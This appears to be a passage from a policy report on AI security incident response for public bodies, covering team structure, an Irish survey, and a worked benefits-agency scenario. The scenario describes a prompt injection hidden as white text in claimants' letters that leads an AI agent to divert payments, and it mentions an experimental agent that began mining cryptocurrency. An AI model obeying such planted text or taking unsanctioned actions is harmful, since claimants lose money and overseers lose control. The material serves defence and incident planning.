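Staff shortages strengthen this case. A week has 168 hours, and if each person covers 35 of them, a body that wants one person on duty at all times needs

168 ÷ 35 = 4.8 people

before it allows for holidays and illness. An agency with six security staff can just about manage this. If it moves two of them to an AI team, neither team can.

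Two teams may also each see only half of an attack. For example, a criminal might steal an engineer's password and use it to rewrite an AI agent's instructions. The cyber security team might reset the password and close the case, while the AI team treats the agent's strange payments as a fault in the model.

Supporters of a separate programme argue that weaknesses in AI are a different kind of problem. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a study for RAND, examines generative AI systems part by part and identifies 31 classes of vulnerability. Most differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws because they come from how a model learns rather than from a mistake in its code. Suppliers can only partly patch many of them. The researchers judge that training data carries the greatest overall risk, and that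 existing tools are poor at detecting many of the ways attackers could exploit these weaknesses.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, similarly argues that ordinary emergency response plans assume that a system behaves predictably, that somebody can patch the flaw, and that the evidence is in familiar places such as system logs. It says very few organisations have a plan for discovering that a prompt injection has been working against their AI assistant for three weeks. *Position* (2024), a paper on how people report AI security problems, goes further and calls the use of existing reporting methods "doomed to fail".

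None of this shows that a public body needs a second team. RAND's list of 31 classes covers the ways a system can be weak, but it doesn't show how often attackers use each one. Reused passwords, a single conventional weakness, may well cause more harm than all 31 classes together. Alhajjar and colleagues also recommend adding AI weaknesses to the frameworks that organisations already use to manage vulnerabilities, which is closer to integrating the work than separating it. The argument in *Position* concerns how people report problems, so it is a stronger case for new report forms than for new departments.

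But a single team works only if somebody in it understands AI models. Otherwise, the team may patch servers well but leave the fraud model to its supplier. This gap won't show up in the team's incident records, because attacks on models are easy to mistake for errors.

For most public bodies, the best arrangement is probably one security team for both AI and conventional systems, with one emergency number and at least one named member who has AI skills and enough time to use them. A separate AI team makes sense for a body that trains many of its own models and faces capable adversaries, such as a large defence ministry. Even then, both teams should answer to the same head of security.

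### How governments divide the work

National governments mostly use mixed arrangements. In Britain, the AI Security Institute leads on testing advanced models and the NCSC is the technical authority on cyber security. Kate told Powell that the two work closely where their roles overlap. In Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) worked with its foreign partners to write the May 2026 guidance on AI agents, so agencies that already warn about phishing also advise on agents.

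The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* calls AI-specific security measures essential and assumes that conventional ones are already in place. It does not cover the theft of a model through a flaw in a network device, even though the target is AI. A public body that relied on this document alone would be unprepared for one of the likelier ways a model could be stolen.

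In the United States, the White House has set up an AI task force to protect Americans from AI's cyber security risks. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that CISA has had no part in the public discussions about it. Experts warned that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. A public body that sets up an AI security office without its existing security team could have the same problem.

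### What Irish public bodies reported

NCSC-IE's survey gives some idea of whether public bodies have the staff for either arrangement. NCSC-IE sent an online questionnaire to 77 representatives of Irish public bodies and received 12 replies (16%), from eight government departments and four agencies.

| Answer | Respondents out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Have AI policies and some basic security controls | 9 |
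| Find data quality a challenge | 7 |
| Find data protection a challenge | 7 |
| Lack access to staff with the required skills | 6 |
| Find budget or resources a challenge | 1 |
| Plan to pilot new AI tools within a year | 7 |
| Plan to add new security controls within a year | 3 |
| Very concerned about staff use of unapproved AI tools | 7 |
| Somewhat concerned about it | 4 |

NCSC-IE found that few bodies have monitoring designed for AI, but it gives no figure. The answers on unapproved tools measure only concern, so they do not show how many employees paste documents into personal chatbot accounts.

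The sample is too small for precise conclusions. If the 12 respondents were a random sample of a large group, the 95% confidence interval for the share without access to skilled staff would be about 21% to 79%. They were not a random sample, since they chose to reply. People interested in AI security may have been more likely to answer, so the true share without access could be higher.

Still, it is worrying that more than twice as many respondents plan to pilot new AI tools as plan to add security controls. Half lack skilled staff but only one named the budget as a challenge, which suggests that more money would not quickly solve the problem. A body that cannot find one AI security specialist can hardly set up a separate AI team. NCSC-IE advises public bodies to include AI risks in their existing security governance and incident response, and to define roles before they deploy a system.

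### The first sign of an attack

Suppose a benefits agency has an AI agent that reads claimants' letters and updates their records. The agency has instructed it to send any request for new bank details to an employee. On Tuesday, a claimant phones to say her payment has not arrived. Her record shows that the agent changed her bank details on Friday, and the call handler finds the same new account number on two other claims.

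No alarm went off, because the agent used its own account to make a change it was permitted to make. The agency learned of the problem only because the call handler looked for the account number elsewhere and knew whom to tell. Complaints and fraud reports therefore need to reach the security team along with technical alerts.

Conventional monitoring can also catch some problems with AI. According to NCSC-IE, the developers of the experimental agent discovered that it had begun mining cryptocurrency when they noticed unusual network traffic. But attackers can prepare for such monitoring. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and make the code harder to detect.

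### Who can switch the system off?

The agency can act before it knows whether this is an attack. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to stop ongoing harm first, with steps they can reverse. If somebody seems to be abusing an agent's tools, the centre recommends turning the tools off or making them read-only, requiring approval for actions with serious consequences, and replacing the passwords and keys for the agent's connections.

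At 10:15 the agency's duty manager makes the agent read-only, so it can still summarise letters but can no longer change records. The finance team holds all payments to the suspicious account. An engineer copies the logs, the letters and the agent's stored memory before anyone resets the system, because a reset would destroy evidence.

A rough calculation shows how little certainty the duty manager needs. Suppose the agent can change at most 20 bank accounts a day, each change diverts a €900 payment, and a day of manual work costs €1,800. These figures are invented. A pause is worthwhile if

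chance of an attack × €18,000 > €1,800

which means any chance above 10%. Three claims with the same new account number easily exceed that. The calculation assumes the attacker would use the agent's full daily limit, so the real threshold may be higher, but a manager who waits for proof is almost certainly waiting too long.

More people should therefore have the power to stop the agent than to restart it. The agency could divide the decisions like this:

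| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Make the agent read-only | The duty manager or the security officer on call, acting alone |
| Close the whole service | The manager responsible for the service |
| Restart the agent | The service manager and the head of security, together |
| Tell claimants and regulators | A senior manager, with advice from the data protection officer |

Night-time attacks need a faster response. Kate told Powell that automated responses will be essential where attacks move faster than people can react, as long as organisations limit what the software may do. The agency could have ordinary software make the agent read-only whenever two claimants switch to the same new account number. This would sometimes restrict the agent unnecessarily, for example when a couple open a joint account, but staff could reverse it in minutes.

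### Manipulation or malfunction?

NIST's *AI Incident Response* separates attacks on AI systems from incidents in which misuse or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. Both call for the same first steps but different repairs, so the agency has to find out which it faces.

An investigation should begin by asking what changed recently. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, suspended its Tessa chatbot after it gave people harmful dieting advice. Nobody had attacked the bot, but NCSC-IE reports that the charity had moved it to a generative AI system and that the failure was attributed to too little testing after the update.

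The table lists other clues. None is conclusive alone.

| What staff find | Malfunction | Manipulated model | Stolen account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from the errors | Nobody in particular | The same few people | The same few people |
| When they began | After an update or a new form | After particular letters arrived | After an unusual login |
| The agent's input | Ordinary letters | Text addressed to an AI | Ordinary letters, or none |
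| The agent's settings | Unchanged, or changed by a known employee | Unchanged | Changed without a reason |

In this case the three letters contain a line of white text on a white background. The line says that a caseworker has already confirmed the new bank details and that the agent should enter them. That looks like manipulation, but the agent might have made the same mistake without the hidden line.

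An engineer can test this on an isolated copy of the agent with no access to real records. One attempt proves little, because the model's responses vary. Suppose the copy changes the bank details in 34 of 50 attempts with the hidden line and in none of 50 without it. Even if the true rate without the line were 6%, the chance of seeing no changes in 50 attempts would be only about 5%, so the hidden line is almost certainly the cause. The test must use the same version of the model as on Friday, which may be difficult if a supplier has since replaced it.

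The test does not identify who wrote the line. The claimants named in the letters are probably victims, since somebody else received their money, so the agency should not freeze their claims.

### The logs investigators need

The engineer could run that test only because the agency had kept the original letters. A summary or a plain-text copy might have lost the white text or made it look like an ordinary sentence. To reconstruct an agent's action, investigators need:

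- the original file or message, along with any documents the agent retrieved
- the full text that went into the model, and its answer
- the version of the model and its instructions at the time
- each use of a tool, with the exact values, such as the new account number
- every change to the agent's memory, and the letter or conversation that led to it
- the account that carried out the action, and the name of anyone who approved it.

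Storage is rarely a good reason to keep fewer records. If the agent handles 75,000 letters a year and each record takes up two megabytes, a year of logs needs 150 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Privacy is a better reason, because the logs contain everything claimants have written about their health and debts. The agency should restrict access to the logs and set a date for deleting them. Before signing a contract, a body that rents its AI also has to check which of these records the supplier keeps and how quickly the supplier will hand them over.

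Engineers can also use the logs to find out how far the attack went. They should search for both the hidden line and its effects, because the attacker may have worded the line differently in other letters. If the agent has changed 240 bank accounts since the first suspicious letter, staff can phone all 240 claimants, which takes 40 hours at ten minutes a call.

### Working by hand and restoring the agent

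Letters keep arriving in the meantime. Suppose the agent normally handles 300 a day and the agency can spare five employees who each process 40. Together they process 200 a day, so the backlog grows by 100 a day and reaches 1,000 after ten working days. Staff should first handle letters from claimants whose payments have stopped. They should not let the agent choose the urgent letters, because another letter might contain instructions that affect its choice.

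Restoring a clean version means something different for each kind of attack. After ransomware, a public body restores its files from a backup. After a prompt injection, the model itself is unchanged, so reinstalling it achieves nothing. The malicious letters are the problem, and the agent will follow them again if they are still in its queue when it restarts. The agency should do the following:

1. Move the malicious letters, and any that resemble them, out of the agent's reach.
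2. Return the agent's memory to its state before the first of those letters arrived.
3. Correct the affected records and pay the claimants who lost money.
4. Have ordinary software block any change of bank details that an employee has not approved. The original rule was only an instruction to the model, which the hidden line overrode.
5. Test the agent with the original letters and with new variations.
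6. Let the agent suggest changes for two weeks while staff make them, then gradually give back its powers.

A poisoned model would also need retraining, which could take weeks. If an attacker had used a stolen password, the agency would need to replace it and look for other changes made from the same account.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry alliance, offers ready-made instructions for many of these tasks. Its *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) includes a chart of who does what in a security team. Its *Defending AI Systems* describes playbooks for poisoned training data, prompt injection, malicious memories and poisoned document stores, with steps for detection, containment and recovery. A small body could adapt one or two of these playbooks for its own system instead of writing a plan from scratch.

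### Whom to tell

The agency needs to tell the three claimants first, since they may have no money for rent. Under the EU's data protection law, it must also notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the NIS2 directive covers the agency and the incident is significant, the agency must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. It will not have finished its investigation by then, so it should state in its first report what it does not yet know.

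The police and the agency's fraud investigators can trace the money. The supplier of the agent may be able to protect its other customers, but may be hard to reach. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that some AI companies dismiss reports about weaknesses in AI or have no way to receive them. A public body should therefore make sure its contract includes a named contact and a response time. It also needs somebody to check its own inbox for warnings every day, as the Medicare breach in Australia showed.

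Other public bodies may be receiving the same letters. The agency can warn them through its national cyber security centre and share the hidden text, the account numbers and the product's name. It should not publish the hidden text until the supplier and other users have had time to respond, because anyone could copy it.

### How the United States shares incident information

The best-known scheme for sharing such details is the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which CISA published in January 2025. It explains how organisations that develop, supply or use AI can voluntarily report incidents and weaknesses, and what CISA may do with the information. CISA promised to update it regularly.

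The playbook depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which keeps expiring. The act gives companies legal protection when they share details of cyber threats. Mondaq's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* lists an exemption from competition law and confidential treatment of commercial information among the act's benefits. The act lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*. President Trump signed another extension on 3 February.

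Another stopgap keeps the protections in place only until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the act lapses again, companies can still follow the playbook, but their lawyers may advise them to share less information.

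CISA also has fewer people to act on what it receives. In *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*, Geller (2026) describes the agency as still recovering from major workforce cuts while it promises deeper partnerships.

Governments have no access to AI companies' internal monitoring, so they depend on voluntary reports to learn of attacks detected that way, according to the American think tank CNAS (2026). For example, Anthropic's monitoring detected a spying campaign, disclosed in late 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's own model for 80% to 90% of the work. A public body cannot count on receiving such warnings, so it should use them to supplement its own checks.

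### What exercises have tested

On 13 June 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents, according to CISA's *Artificial Intelligence*. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through how they would respond to an imaginary incident. About 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries took part in this and a second exercise, which Microsoft and the AI company Scale AI hosted.

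CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes exercises intended to examine how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident, what information they could share, and where their plans and the government's needed improvement. The second exercise tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems.

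Exercises like these can reveal that two organisations each expect the other to make a phone call, but not whether an engineer would find the hidden text in a letter or whether the off switch works. The participants were specialists, so the results may not apply well to a council with a three-person IT team.

A public body can run a more practical exercise in half a day. It can send its agent a harmless letter with hidden instructions, without warning the staff on duty, and measure four things:

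- how long it takes for someone to notice
- how long it takes to reach a person with the authority to stop the agent
- whether engineers can produce a complete record of one action
- how many letters the staff can process by hand in an hour.

The last figure is worth checking every year, because it will probably fall as employees who remember the manual process leave.

### Who decides to add measures, and when to remove them?

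After an incident like the one at the benefits agency, the senior manager who is accountable for the service and its budget should decide whether baseline measures are still enough. The head of security understands the threat but may not bear the consequences of a slower service, while the service's staff may underestimate the threat. The supplier should provide evidence but have no say in the decision, because it may be selling the extra defence.

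Lasting measures need stronger evidence than temporary ones. The duty manager can require human approval for a week on suspicion alone, but a filter or redesign that costs €1 million needs a better case. To make that case, the manager can use signs that an adversary has taken an interest in the AI, the results of red-teaming, and the body's own estimate of what an attack would cost. If letters about three unrelated claims contained the same hidden instruction and the money was going to one account, that would come close to justifying the expense.

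| Evidence for additional measures | When to step back down |
|---|---|
| The same hidden instruction appears in several unrelated claims | Checks of several thousand later letters find nothing similar |
| Somebody publishes a working attack on the body's product | The supplier closes the route, and the body's own test of the attack and its variations fails |
| The AI gains a tool or data that an adversary would want | The body removes the tool or the data |
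| A red team causes serious harm through the model | A redesign makes that harm impossible, whatever the model does |

Public bodies often find it harder to remove a measure than to add one, because no manager wants to be the person who switched off a filter a month before an attack. The measure then stays for years, flagging honest people's letters and taking up staff time needed elsewhere. Managers can avoid this by setting every additional measure to end on a fixed date, such as six months after it starts, unless somebody makes a fresh case for it.

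An agency can use random checks to help decide whether to stop a protective measure. For example, if staff check 3,000 randomly chosen letters and find no manipulation, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. This estimate holds only if the checks would detect an attack, and the rate may be low because the measure is keeping attackers away. The agency should therefore remove one measure at a time and continue the checks for a few months afterwards.

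The agency should also consider how long each measure would take to restore. Staff can bring back human approval of bank details in an hour, so the agency risks little by relaxing it. A specialist who leaves because there is too little work may take a year to replace, so the agency should give that person other security work in quiet periods. It should always keep the limits that ordinary software places on the agent, because they are part of the baseline.
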